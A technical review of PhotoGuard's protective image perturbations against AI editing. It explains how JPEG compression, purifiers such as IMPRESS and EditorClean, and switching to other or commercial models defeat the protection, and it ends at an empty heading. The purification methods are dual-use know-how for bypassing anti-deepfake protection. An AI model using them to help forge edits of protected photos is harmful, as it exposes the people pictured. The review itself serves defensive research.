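# The limits of PhotoGuard: how protective perturbations on images fail when the image or the editing model changes

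## How PhotoGuard works and which limits its authors admitted

PhotoGuard is a method for protecting photos against editing by AI image generators. Hadi Salman, Alaa Khaddaj, Guillaume Leclerc, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They showed an early version in late 2022 and published a full description in February 2023. Before the owner posts a photo online, PhotoGuard alters its pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. If someone later asks an AI model to edit the photo, the alteration is supposed to make the result look visibly wrong. The researchers call this process immunization, and the alteration is a protective perturbation.

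In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) address the problem that anyone can save a picture from a web page, give it to an image generator with a phrase such as "two men in a wedding", and get back a convincing photo of an event that never happened. Forgers could already do this with Photoshop, but according to the paper, it no longer takes special skill or expensive equipment.

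The protector is the person who perturbs a photo before posting it, and the adversary is the person who finds it and tries to edit it. The PhotoGuard paper calls its own protective methods "attacks", a term from the research field that supplied the technique, where the usual purpose is to make an AI model fail.

### How a latent diffusion model edits a photo

PhotoGuard was designed to work against Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that an encoder first turns a photo's pixels into a much more compact set of numbers, the latent representation. A second network, the denoiser, processes that representation, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

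Most of the image generation happens in the middle step, denoising. In training, developers gradually mix random noise into the representations of real images until only noise is left, and the denoiser learns to predict the noise added at each stage. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise it predicts, until it reaches the representation of a new and plausible image. The model also converts the text prompt into numbers, which steer each of these steps.

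To edit a photo, the model starts from a noised version of the photo's representation, so the output keeps something of the original. The user can also mark regions that must stay as they are, usually the faces, and the model repaints everything else. Either way, the photo reaches the denoiser only through the encoder, so a misleading representation from the encoder affects every later step.

### Computing a perturbation

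An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an image that causes a neural network to make a serious error. The standard example involves a classifier, a model that assigns labels to images. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can make it give a photo a label they choose, using changes too small for a person to notice.

Finding such a change is an optimization problem. A loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired wrong output, and the solution is the perturbation δ that minimizes this loss without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed limit ε.

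The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each pixel value would lower the loss, then moves each value one small, fixed step in that direction. Wherever the total change exceeds ε, it cuts the change back to ε (the "projection"). It then repeats these steps from the altered image. The code for PhotoGuard's public demo on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, follows the same steps but begins with a random perturbation and shrinks the step size as it goes.

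The PhotoGuard paper sets ε, the most any color value may shift, to 16/255 and runs the search for 200 steps of 2/255 each. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 for each color channel, ε is a shift of 16. Eight steps in one direction reach that limit, so most of the 200 go toward finding the most damaging combination of small shifts. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three color channels has 786,432 values to adjust, which is why a change nobody can see can do so much. Random noise of the same size pushes those values in no particular direction, so its effects mostly cancel out.

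### The encoder attack and the diffusion attack

PhotoGuard's simpler method, the encoder attack, goes after the first step of the model. The protector looks for the perturbation that solves

minimize ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photo, δ the perturbation, and E the encoder, so E(x + δ) is the representation of the protected photo. The protector chooses z_target in advance; in the paper it is typically the representation of a plain gray image. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences between the components of the two representations. The condition on the right sets the budget by limiting ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, to at most ε. The resulting photo looks normal to people, but its representation is close to that of a gray image.

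Salman and colleagues point out that their method has a weakness because the denoiser still receives the prompt. When they protected a photo of two men with the encoder attack and asked for "two men in a wedding", the model still drew two men in wedding suits, though the picture had visible flaws.

The diffusion attack is meant to suppress the influence of the prompt as well. Its target is the finished picture:

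minimize ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Now f is the entire model, from encoder through denoising to decoder, so f(x + δ) is the final edited image. The target x_target is also an image, such as plain gray or random noise. In the wedding example, no suits appeared. The formula leaves out the prompt and the random starting noise, although both affect the output of f and the protector doesn't know which ones an adversary will use.

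This second method is much harder to compute. Projected gradient descent needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which here means tracing the effect of each pixel through every denoising step. The intermediate results did not fit in the memory of the largest graphics processor the authors used, a 40-gigabyte A100, so they traced the gradient through only a few steps. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) reports that they used four steps, while the edits in the PhotoGuard experiments ran for 100. The diffusion attack therefore optimizes against a shortened version of the process it is supposed to disrupt, but the PhotoGuard authors' evidence indicates that it still works.

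### The test on Stable Diffusion

That evidence comes from one model, Stable Diffusion v1.5. Salman and colleagues tried two kinds of task. In one, the model produced a variation of a whole picture, such as a black cow on a beach from a photo of a white cow. In the other, it repainted everything outside a protected region, as with the two men, who were watching a tennis match in the original photo. The researchers judged by eye that the edits of protected photos were unrealistic, more so with the diffusion attack than with the encoder attack.

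For their measurements, the researchers generated 60 edits from a variety of images and prompts. Each edit depends on a random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. For each photo, they first searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version, then used the same seed on the protected version. Otherwise, different starting noise alone could have made the two edits differ.

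They then measured how closely each edit of a protected photo resembled the edit of the same photo without protection. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures region by region and equals 1 when they are identical. Another, PSNR, compares them pixel by pixel, and a higher number means a closer match. A third, FID, compares whole sets of images and rises as they become less alike. As a baseline, they added random noise of the same strength as their perturbations.

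| What the protector added | SSIM | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.75 ± 0.13 | 19.21 ± 4.00 | 82.57 |
| Encoder attack | 0.58 ± 0.11 | 14.91 ± 2.78 | 130.6 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 13.58 ± 2.23 | 167.6 |

The figures after ± are one standard deviation over the 60 images.

The methods rank in the same order on all three measures, and both attacks clearly have an effect that random noise does not. But edits under random noise have a similarity of only 0.75 to the unprotected ones, although the authors describe the two as almost identical. The authors also cite an FID "far from zero" as evidence that their methods work, but the FID for random noise is far from zero too. The fair measure of PhotoGuard's effect is the difference from the random-noise baseline, which is 0.17 on SSIM for the encoder attack and 0.25 for the diffusion attack. Scores also vary widely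 between photos, so the encoder attack may have changed the edit of some photos hardly more than noise did for others.

A low score also doesn't show that the edit is bad, only that it has changed. If the model had dressed the two men in different suits and placed them in a different church, similarity would fall, but the adversary would still have a usable fake. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticizes the field's usual tests for comparing one edit with another and overlooking whether the protected photo still yields a picture that fits the prompt.

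The PhotoGuard paper partly anticipates the complaint. It compares the edited pictures with their prompts using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space to measure how well they match, and reports a poorer match after the diffusion attack. It reports no such comparison for the encoder attack, where one would expect the match to decline less, given the wedding suits.

Editing the unprotected and protected photos with the same seed isolates the effect of the perturbation. However, the authors searched for a good seed on the unprotected photo, and an adversary can search for one on the protected photo. The experiment does not measure how often such a search would succeed.

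Two conditions that never varied in the experiments matter more for the rest of this report. The protected photo always went into the editing model exactly as it came out of PhotoGuard, and that model was always the one on which the authors had computed the perturbation. They write that their methods can be applied to other diffusion models, but this means only that a protector can run the procedure again on another model. It doesn't show whether a perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion v1.5 would protect a photo from edits by a different model.

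### What the authors conceded

Salman and colleagues acknowledge and discuss both gaps in Section 5 of their paper. The section has the same wording in the February 2023 preprint and in the version published that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

The first limit the authors admitted is that the perturbation "may be ineffective" once the photo is transformed or purified, meaning processed to strip out the perturbation while leaving the picture usable. They give cropping, filters and rotation as examples and add "other means". Projected gradient descent tunes δ to the exact grid of pixel values that the encoder will receive, and all of these operations alter that grid. The authors considered the problem solvable because earlier research had produced perturbations that survive such changes, but they did not build or test a version of PhotoGuard that does.

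PhotoGuard's authors gave a general warning, but neither version of their paper mentions JPEG compression, a very common image transformation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave a more specific and damaging warning in April 2023, when they identified JPEG compression as a major weakness after testing it with PhotoGuard's own code.

The second concession concerns changes to the model. The authors write that their perturbations "are not guaranteed to be effective against the future versions" of today's generators. A perturbation computed on one model can also work on another, which is called transferability, but they expected no perturbation to transfer perfectly. They argued that the companies that develop the models should guarantee the protection. They also knew that earlier perturbations, meant to keep personal photos from being useful for training facial recognition systems, could often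 be defeated just by waiting for a newer model.

This concession is too narrow because it covers only future models, and an adversary can pick a different model today. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on the same problem, states flatly that such perturbations do not transfer from one diffusion model to another. Salman went further than the PhotoGuard paper when he told VentureBeat in 2023 that a fully effective PhotoGuard would need versions tailored to specific models "that are present now and would emerge in the future".

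In Gizmodo's *Who Is Working to End the Threat of AI-Generated Deepfakes*, from November 2022, Salman said that PhotoGuard needed only a few seconds per photo, while Mądry called it more a proof of concept than a product. In the same article, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, objected that whoever protects a photo gets essentially one try, which has to defeat every later attempt. Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo added that a photo cannot be taken back once it is online. I think both are raising the same concern as the paper's second limit.

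In July 2023, MIT publicized the work more widely. MIT EECS's announcement, *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, warned that PhotoGuard is "not a panacea" and that people with bad intentions could try to undo the protection by adding noise, cropping or rotating. It quoted Salman as saying that "much work is needed to make this protection practical". But it also said that the encoder attack makes manipulating a photo with the model "nearly impossible", a claim too strong to rest on 60 edits on a single model. VentureBeat presented PhotoGuard as a tool against DALL-E and Midjourney, two commercial generators that the paper's experiments did not include. More usefully, it also reported that the research team recommended that people not yet use PhotoGuard to immunize their photos.

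Salman and colleagues claim less for PhotoGuard in their paper than its publicity suggested. They grant at the outset that nobody can eliminate malicious editing, and they aim only to make it harder. By that standard, a workaround does not refute PhotoGuard if it takes substantial effort. Training a new model to get past the protection takes such effort, but saving the file again in another format or using a different generator takes almost none.

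## Removing the perturbation by compression and purification

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved protected photos as JPEG files and then edited them with Stable Diffusion v1.5, the same model they had used to compute the perturbations.

One of their photos showed a dog in the grass, and the prompt asked for heavy rain and muddy ground. When the encoder attack protected the photo, the edit lost the original dog, and a front paw blended into something like foam. When the protected photo was compressed to JPEG quality 65 before editing, the result looked much like an edit of the unprotected photo, and the rain was if anything more prominent.

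JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower settings discard more detail. The encoder attack stopped working at a quality between 95 and 85. The diffusion attack stopped working between 85 and 75, on a photo whose background and clothing the model repainted. This compression is mild, and people may apply it unintentionally, for example by taking a screenshot on a device that saves screenshots as JPEG.

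Other simple changes did much less. The PhotoGuard paper had raised rotation as a concern, but the encoder attack survived every rotation that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried, as well as a horizontal flip. They suspect that the encoder responds to a turned or mirrored photo much as it does to the original. Gaussian blur didn't help the adversary either, because it destroyed the photo's own detail. Only a strong median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, seemed to start bringing the dog back.

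These results come from a few example images judged by eye, so they don't provide a success rate. The researchers also ran the encoder attack's search for 40 steps, compared with 200 in the PhotoGuard paper, and a longer search might have shifted the thresholds. Larger tests by other groups have since confirmed that JPEG compression weakens PhotoGuard, though on average part of the protection remains.

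### What JPEG does to a small change

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checkerboards. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes a coefficient for each pattern, which measures how much of it the block contains. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the picture, software multiplies the whole number by the step size, which does not restore what the rounding removed. Fine patterns generally get larger steps because people see them poorly, and all steps grow as the quality setting falls.

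Suppose a perturbation changes every pixel in a block by 16 gray levels, up or down, which is PhotoGuard's full budget. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so if the change is spread evenly over the 64 patterns, each coefficient changes by about 16 as well. Now take a pattern for which the standard JPEG brightness table has the entry 56. The usual scaling rule turns that entry into a step of 39 at quality 65 and a step of 6 at quality 95:

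- Quality 65: 16/39 = 0.41, which rounds to 0, so the restored change is 0.
- Quality 95: 16/6 = 2.67, which rounds to 3, so the restored change is 18.

The example assumes that the photo contains almost none of this pattern, as in a patch of clear sky. Where the photo contains more of it, JPEG rounds the sum of the photo's coefficient and the perturbation's, so rounding may erase the change or enlarge it to a full quantization step. Real perturbations are also spread unevenly, because projected gradient descent puts the change wherever it misleads the encoder most.

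The arithmetic explains how JPEG can erase a perturbation, but it doesn't predict the quality settings at which attacks fail. At quality 75 the step is 28, so a lone value of 16 would round up to 28 and survive, but the encoder attack had already failed by quality 85. One plausible reason is that the perturbation depends on a precise combination of many small changes, so altering some of them is enough to break it.

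### Searching for a photo that survives the encoder

JPEG compression defeats PhotoGuard incidentally, whereas *IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a purification method designed to remove the perturbation. The method uses a side effect of the protection. When Stable Diffusion encodes and then decodes an ordinary photo, the result is almost unchanged, but a protected photo comes back visibly different because the encoder has given it a misleading representation. An adversary can observe this mismatch without having seen the original.

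IMPRESS looks for a picture close to the protected photo that does survive the round trip. It starts from the protected photo with a little random noise added, and adjusts the pixels by projected gradient descent to

minimize ‖x_pur − D(E(x_pur))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x_pur, x_ptb) − Δ, 0)

Here x_pur is the purified photo, x_ptb the protected one, E the encoder and D the decoder. The consistency loss measures how much the purified photo changes when the model encodes and decodes it. The similarity loss keeps the search from settling on an unrelated picture that also changes little under this process. It uses LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, and stays at zero until that difference exceeds the allowance Δ. The constant α sets the balance between the two losses.

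Cao and colleagues tested this on 80 face photos they had protected with a version of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack. Stable Diffusion then repainted the backgrounds. As in the PhotoGuard paper, a higher score means less of the protection remains.

| Treatment before editing | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 14.24 ± 1.57 |
| IMPRESS | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 15.61 ± 2.03 |
| JPEG at quality 15 | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 15.51 ± 1.69 |
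| Shrinking and enlarging | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 14.94 ± 1.59 |
| Random noise | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 11.06 ± 0.94 |

The gains are small, only about as large as the variation around the averages, though with 80 photos they are probably real. They are also hard to judge because the paper doesn't report what an unprotected photo would score after IMPRESS. That score would fall short of a perfect 1, since purification alters any photo a little. The example pictures are better evidence because the edits have no obvious flaws after purification, but there are only a handful of them. Heavy JPEG compression did about as well as IMPRESS, which weakens the case for IMPRESS. Cao and colleagues take this result as a sign that protection against editing is especially fragile.

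IMPRESS worked better against Glaze, a tool that perturbs artworks to prevent style mimicry. The researchers rebuilt Glaze from its published description, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 works by an artist, and had two automatic classifiers judge whether the model's new images matched the artist's style. The classifiers recognized the style in about 42% of images when Glaze had protected the training works. After IMPRESS was applied to the protected works, they recognized it in 87% and 82% of images, compared with 91% and 95% for unprotected works. The test is coarse, because an image passed if the right genre was among the classifier's top three out of 39.

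Glaze's developers, Shawn Shan and colleagues, replied in December 2023 with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They ran the IMPRESS code and found that it had little effect for artists other than famous historical figures already in the model's training data. They also criticized the evaluation metrics and reported that purifying unprotected artworks made imitation worse. The first objection is serious because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on Monet's work and the prompts in the IMPRESS experiment contained the artist's name, so a good imitation could have come from that training rather than from the purified works. The objection doesn't apply to PhotoGuard, where the adversary edits one particular photo and the model doesn't need to learn from it.

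Cao and colleagues tested whether a protector could prevent this kind of purification by adding the consistency loss to its own objective, so that the perturbation would pass the IMPRESS test. For Glaze, they varied the weight of this loss from about 10% to 95% of the total. At the best setting, purification still brought recognition back to about 82%, and at the highest weight the protection itself mostly stopped working. The same change did not help PhotoGuard, as purification still raised SSIM from 0.42 to 0.52. The two goals conflict because the perturbation works by giving the photo a wrong representation, while the consistency loss is low only when the decoder can recover the photo from its representation.

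### Perturbations built to survive

The standard remedy is older than PhotoGuard. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues, among them PhotoGuard's co-author Andrew Ilyas, published a way to optimize a perturbation over many transformations at once. Applied to the encoder attack, it would

minimize the average over t of ‖E(t(x + δ)) − z_target‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where t is a transformation drawn at random from a list, such as a crop or a rotation. The resulting perturbation works reasonably well under all of them instead of perfectly under none. JPEG needs an extra trick, because rounding gives projected gradient descent no direction to follow, but researchers had already built a smooth substitute for it in 2017.

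The protector has to list the transformations in advance, and the adversary can then choose one that is not on the list. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual order. In ordinary research on adversarial perturbations, the person who makes the perturbation moves last and can adapt it to whatever cleaning step a classifier uses.

*DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) builds JPEG into the perturbation. The method first converts the photo into JPEG's rounded coefficients, by default at quality 95. It then changes each of these whole numbers by at most one step, decodes the picture, and runs it through the encoder. According to *Supplementary for DCT-Shield* (2025), every pass moves the coefficients in whichever direction shrinks the encoder's representation toward zero. Because the changes come after the rounding, the search never has to go through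 the rounding step.

DCT-Shield disrupted edits about as much as PhotoGuard did, with an FID of 316 against 337 on 150 photos. The edits were made with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written instructions. DCT-Shield left fewer visible traces, with an FID of 35 between protected and original photos, against 58 for PhotoGuard. In an example with a Bengal cat, it kept working after compression at every quality from 95 down to 65, while most older methods failed.

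That last result comes from experiment and does not follow from the design. One step at quality 95 is about a seventh of a step at quality 65, so by the arithmetic above, much of the change should be lost in the second rounding. A protector can get larger steps by building the perturbation at a lower quality setting, but this makes the noise easier to see.

*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) addresses purification in general. It observes that natural photos contain little energy in fine detail, and that existing perturbations add conspicuously more. A purifier can remove this excess without any information about how the image was protected. The paper therefore argues that a perturbation should be hard to recognize as noise as well as hard for people to see.

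BlurGuard does this by blurring the perturbation but not the photo. It uses an existing segmentation model to divide the photo into regions, then sets a blur strength for each region that keeps the protected photo's mix of coarse and fine detail close to the original's. With the strengths fixed, it computes the perturbation using PhotoGuard's encoder objective plus a penalty for any frequency band that differs from the original.

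Kim and colleagues then tried seven purification methods, including JPEG, IMPRESS and several that use diffusion models to clean the photo, and counted the result most favorable to the adversary. In a test on 80 pictures of animals and objects, PhotoGuard's FID fell from 202 to 92, keeping 46% of its effect, while BlurGuard's fell from 116 to 108, keeping 93%. These percentages overstate BlurGuard's advantage because it starts out much weaker. After purification, it leads PhotoGuard by 108 to 92.

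A second test, in which the model repainted the surroundings of 80 faces, supports BlurGuard more strongly. Before purification, PhotoGuard scored 171 and BlurGuard 163. The best purifier brought PhotoGuard down to 132, while none of the seven lowered BlurGuard's score. Some made the edits worse, apparently because they removed real detail from the photo and left the smooth perturbation behind. But all seven purifiers predate BlurGuard, and none was designed to target a smooth perturbation.

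### Purifying with a different kind of model

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents newer tools for the adversary. The main purifier, EditorClean, uses FLUX.1, an image generator with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion v1.5. The researchers trained it to remove random noise from about 2,000 ordinary photos. None of them were protected, but EditorClean still handles the protective perturbation as noise to remove when it redraws the picture.

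They tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks: PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint. They did not test DCT-Shield or BlurGuard. They also purified unprotected photos in the same way, a comparison missing from the IMPRESS study. The table gives PSNR for edits by Stable Diffusion v1.5, each measured against the edit of the untouched original.

| Treatment before editing | Photo protected by PhotoGuard | Unprotected photo |
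|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | identical |
| JPEG | 16.39 | 22.23 |
| IMPRESS | 14.33 | 20.79 |
| GridPure | 16.11 | 16.61 |
| VAE-Trans | 16.88 | 17.55 |
| EditorClean | 17.52 | 19.58 |

The gap between the two columns shows how much of the protection is left. JPEG compression hardly harms an unprotected photo, but it leaves a gap of almost 6, so much of PhotoGuard's effect remains. GridPure, which cleans a photo patch by patch with a diffusion model, and VAE-Trans, a retrained version of Stable Diffusion's encoder, close the gap almost completely. However, both also alter unprotected photos enough to change the edits. EditorClean gives the adversary the best result overall, although PhotoGuard resisted it more than the other five protections did.

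IMPRESS left the edits slightly worse than no purification, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to detail lost through repeated encoding and decoding. In the BlurGuard experiments, IMPRESS helped against PhotoGuard, but less than JPEG did. Part of the difference from Cao and colleagues' results may be that they protected their photos with the diffusion attack, while the two later studies used the encoder attack. IMPRESS is not a dependable way around PhotoGuard, but other evidence is now enough to show PhotoGuard's weakness.

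Zhao and colleagues also used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, to estimate how good the edits look and how well they fit their prompts. Edits of photos protected by PhotoGuard scored −0.25. Compressing the protected photos with JPEG raised the score to −0.04, and running them through EditorClean raised it to 0.02, close to the 0.06 for unprotected photos that had also gone through EditorClean. By this measure, even JPEG reverses most of PhotoGuard's effect.

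A stronger perturbation would be harder to remove, but PhotoGuard can't strengthen it much without visibly degrading the photo. Zhao and colleagues already found clear distortions in the protected photos at a budget of 16/255. When they halved the budget to make the perturbation less visible, EditorClean brought the PSNR to 19.38, just below its ceiling of 19.58.

It is not known whether BlurGuard or DCT-Shield would hold up better than PhotoGuard. EditorClean was trained to remove random noise, and BlurGuard's smooth perturbation looks quite different, so EditorClean's success against PhotoGuard doesn't guarantee that it would work against BlurGuard. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues are pessimistic about all such methods. They argue that if a person can still recognize what a protected photo shows, some process for recovering its content must exist, since human vision is one. That alone would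 not defeat PhotoGuard, which aims only to make editing take more work. But EditorClean took about four hours to train on a single consumer graphics card and needs about a minute per photo, so the extra work is small.

An adversary may not need a purifier. Zhao and colleagues also gave protected photos to five other editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, without cleaning them first. In their examples, all five systems made the requested edits about as well as on unprotected photos.

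## Why protection computed on one model fails on another

Projected gradient descent needs a model's weights, and OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their image editors. The protected photos that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro edited so easily must therefore have carried perturbations computed on another model. Researchers call this model a surrogate because it stands in for the one the adversary will use. How well the protection works on the adversary's model depends on what the two models have in common.

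### What the two models must share

For a small perturbation, the effect on an encoder is roughly linear:

E(x + δ) ≈ E(x) + J δ

The Jacobian, J, is a table of numbers showing how strongly each pixel value affects each component of the representation. The encoder attack finds a combination of small pixel changes, δ, that J turns into a large shift in the representation. A second encoder has a different Jacobian, J′, so the same δ moves its representation far only if J′ also amplifies δ.

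If the two encoders had nothing in common, the perturbation would affect the second one no more than random noise would. Two unrelated directions in a space of 786,432 pixel values typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√786,432, or 0.001. Real encoders learn from similar photos and become sensitive to some of the same patterns, so the perturbation can keep part of its effect on the second encoder.

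The encoder attack should carry over best to a model with the same encoder, because that model's denoiser receives exactly the misleading representation that the protector computed, even if the denoiser is different. Developers often reuse encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 all have the same one, as does InstructPix2Pix, whose developers retrained Stable Diffusion's denoiser to follow instructions. Stable Diffusion 3, however, has a new encoder, which produces 16 numbers for each position in the image instead of 4, and its denoiser has a different architecture.

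The diffusion attack fits its perturbation to the whole model, and also to whatever prompt the protector fed to the denoiser during the search.

### Transfer between open models

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, computed PhotoGuard perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then edited the photos with that model and others. They measured PSNR between the edits of protected and unprotected photos, where a lower score means more disruption. With the encoder attack, PSNR was 14.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 14.58 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12.69 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 14.33 on InstructPix2Pix, so by this measure the attack was no weaker on the other models. The diffusion attack transferred almost as well. *MIRAGE*'s statement that perturbations do not transfer between diffusion models is therefore too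 broad, at least for models that share an encoder.

Stable Diffusion 3 was harder to attack. On a separate set of 500 generated pictures, the encoder attack scored 14.75 on the surrogate and 19.24 on Stable Diffusion 3, while the diffusion attack scored 14.71 and 18.71.

*Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 100 portraits, landscapes and artworks, using each model both to compute the protection and to edit protected images. The table gives PSNR for the encoder attack.

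| Surrogate | Edited with InstructPix2Pix | Edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Edited with Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 16.15 | 16.84 | 20.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.83 | 16.02 | 20.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.50 | 16.63 | 18.14 |

Perturbations are best compared within a column, where the editing model stays the same. In the first and third columns, perturbations from a model with a different encoder disrupt the edit less, which fits the shared-encoder explanation. The middle column does not fit it, because perturbations from Stable Diffusion 3 disrupted Stable Diffusion 1.4 slightly more than those from InstructPix2Pix did, even though Stable Diffusion 3 has a different encoder. Edits by Stable Diffusion 1.4 may change a great deal after any disturbance, but the experiment has no random-noise baseline to test this.

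The table also shows that transfer is only part of the difficulty with Stable Diffusion 3. Even a perturbation computed directly on that model scored 18.14, compared with 16.02 for one computed and tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's greater resilience.

These scores measure only how much an edit changed. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, from largely the same research group, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the edits. It counted protection as successful only if both models found that the edit had failed to follow the prompt or was visibly degraded. On Stable Diffusion 3, the encoder attack succeeded for 63% of photos when the protector computed the perturbation on that same model, and for 37% when the protector computed it on InstructPix2Pix. The diffusion attack's success rate fell from 67% to 31%.

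The judges agreed with human evaluators 74% of the time, about as often as the evaluators agreed with one another (76%). But the paper gives no failure rate for unprotected photos. Editing models make mistakes on those too, so some of the failures counted in the 31% and 37% would have happened without protection.

### Attempts to improve transfer

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, TDAE, to make perturbations less specific to the surrogate. It rests on the idea that a perturbation can work for a narrow or a broad reason. If the disruption disappears as soon as δ changes slightly, it will probably also disappear when the model changes slightly. TDAE therefore looks for a perturbation around which the disruption stays nearly constant. In simplified form, it solves

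minimize −L(δ) + λ ‖∇L(δ)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L measures how far the edit departs from the edit of the unprotected photo. The second term penalizes a steep gradient, and λ sets its weight.

TDAE also varies the prompt. At intervals, it holds the perturbation fixed and searches for a small change to the prompt's numerical representation that makes the edit work again. It then improves the perturbation against this altered prompt, so that the protection doesn't depend on exactly how one model encodes the prompt.

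TDAE's gains were consistent but modest. With perturbations computed on InstructPix2Pix and images edited by Stable Diffusion 3, TDAE lowered the diffusion attack's PSNR from 22.08 to 20.96. A diffusion attack computed on Stable Diffusion 3 itself gave a PSNR of 18.43, so TDAE closed just under a third of the gap.

Lee and colleagues instead trained a single pattern that a protector can add to any photo. The pattern makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 process the photo as if it showed something else, such as a tiger. Adding it takes almost no time, whereas the diffusion attack took about 212 seconds per photo on a graphics processor. On Stable Diffusion 3, the pattern reached a PSNR of 17.63 with a budget of 10/255, better than either PhotoGuard attack at 16/255, but on SSIM it was no better than the diffusion attack. An adversary who recovers a shared pattern could subtract it from every photo that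 uses it. Lee and colleagues answer that protectors can train many different patterns.

### What happens when the prompt changes

*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* tested how much the protection depends on the prompt. For each of 100 images, the researchers computed perturbations with one editing prompt, then tried that prompt and five new ones with different meanings. They limited the perturbations to 0.03, about half PhotoGuard's usual limit of 16/255. The percentages are success rates according to the two AI judges. HQ-Edit is another model that edits photos from written instructions.

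| Editing model | Encoder attack, original prompt | Encoder attack, new prompts | Diffusion attack, original prompt | Diffusion attack, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 75% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63% | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| HQ-Edit | 84% | 62% | 88% | 51% |

Both attacks succeeded less often with the new prompts. The encoder attack computes its perturbation without a prompt, so its drop cannot be explained by the perturbation depending on a particular prompt. More likely, the editing models could carry out the new prompts more easily, or the judges accepted the results more readily.

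The encoder attack can therefore serve as a control. On Stable Diffusion 3, the diffusion attack lost 10 percentage points more than the encoder attack, and on HQ-Edit it lost 15 more. Those differences are a better estimate of how much optimizing for the wrong prompt weakens the attack. On InstructPix2Pix, the diffusion attack lost less than the encoder attack. The evidence supports some dependence on the prompt, but much less than the raw drops suggest.

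### Commercial editors

Commercial services are the easiest tool for most adversaries, and *MIRAGE* contains the most informative test of them. In June 2026, it submitted 148 photos, protected with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. For PhotoGuard and similar methods, it computed the perturbations on FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a recent open-weight editor.

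A protector could in principle avoid using a surrogate by sending a service many slightly different versions of a photo and observing how the edits change. *MIRAGE* estimates that this would cost more than $50 per image. At 15 to 30 seconds per request, even 1,000 requests would take four to eight hours.

| Method | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
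| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| *MIRAGE* | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The first four rows give the share of edits that an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, counted as failures. The 2.0% on Grok Imagine is three of 148 photos. The encoder attack here was a variant that pushes the photo's representation away from its original value instead of toward a gray image.

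Even these low figures probably overstate the protection. For 100 of the photos, the judge passed an edit only if it followed the instruction, added nothing else, preserved the subject and kept the picture's quality, so an ordinary editing mistake counted as successful protection. For the other 48, which showed people, the judge decided only whether the edited picture still showed the same person. The examples in *MIRAGE* also suggest that the figures are too high, because the commercial edits of PhotoGuard images were of high quality and some simply did not follow the instruction. *MIRAGE* gives no failure rate for unprotected photos under either rule, so PhotoGuard's true effect on these services could be zero.

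The perturbations did work on the surrogate, visibly degrading the example edits. *MIRAGE* states that methods such as PhotoGuard "already work well against open-source image-editors". That is fair for an unpurified photo edited with the model used to compute the perturbation, but the evidence on purification and Stable Diffusion 3 shows that the claim does not hold more broadly.

BlurGuard scored low even though its smooth perturbations had survived purification far better than PhotoGuard's. Progress on making perturbations survive compression has not solved the separate problem of making them transfer to a new model.

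### Making the service refuse the photo

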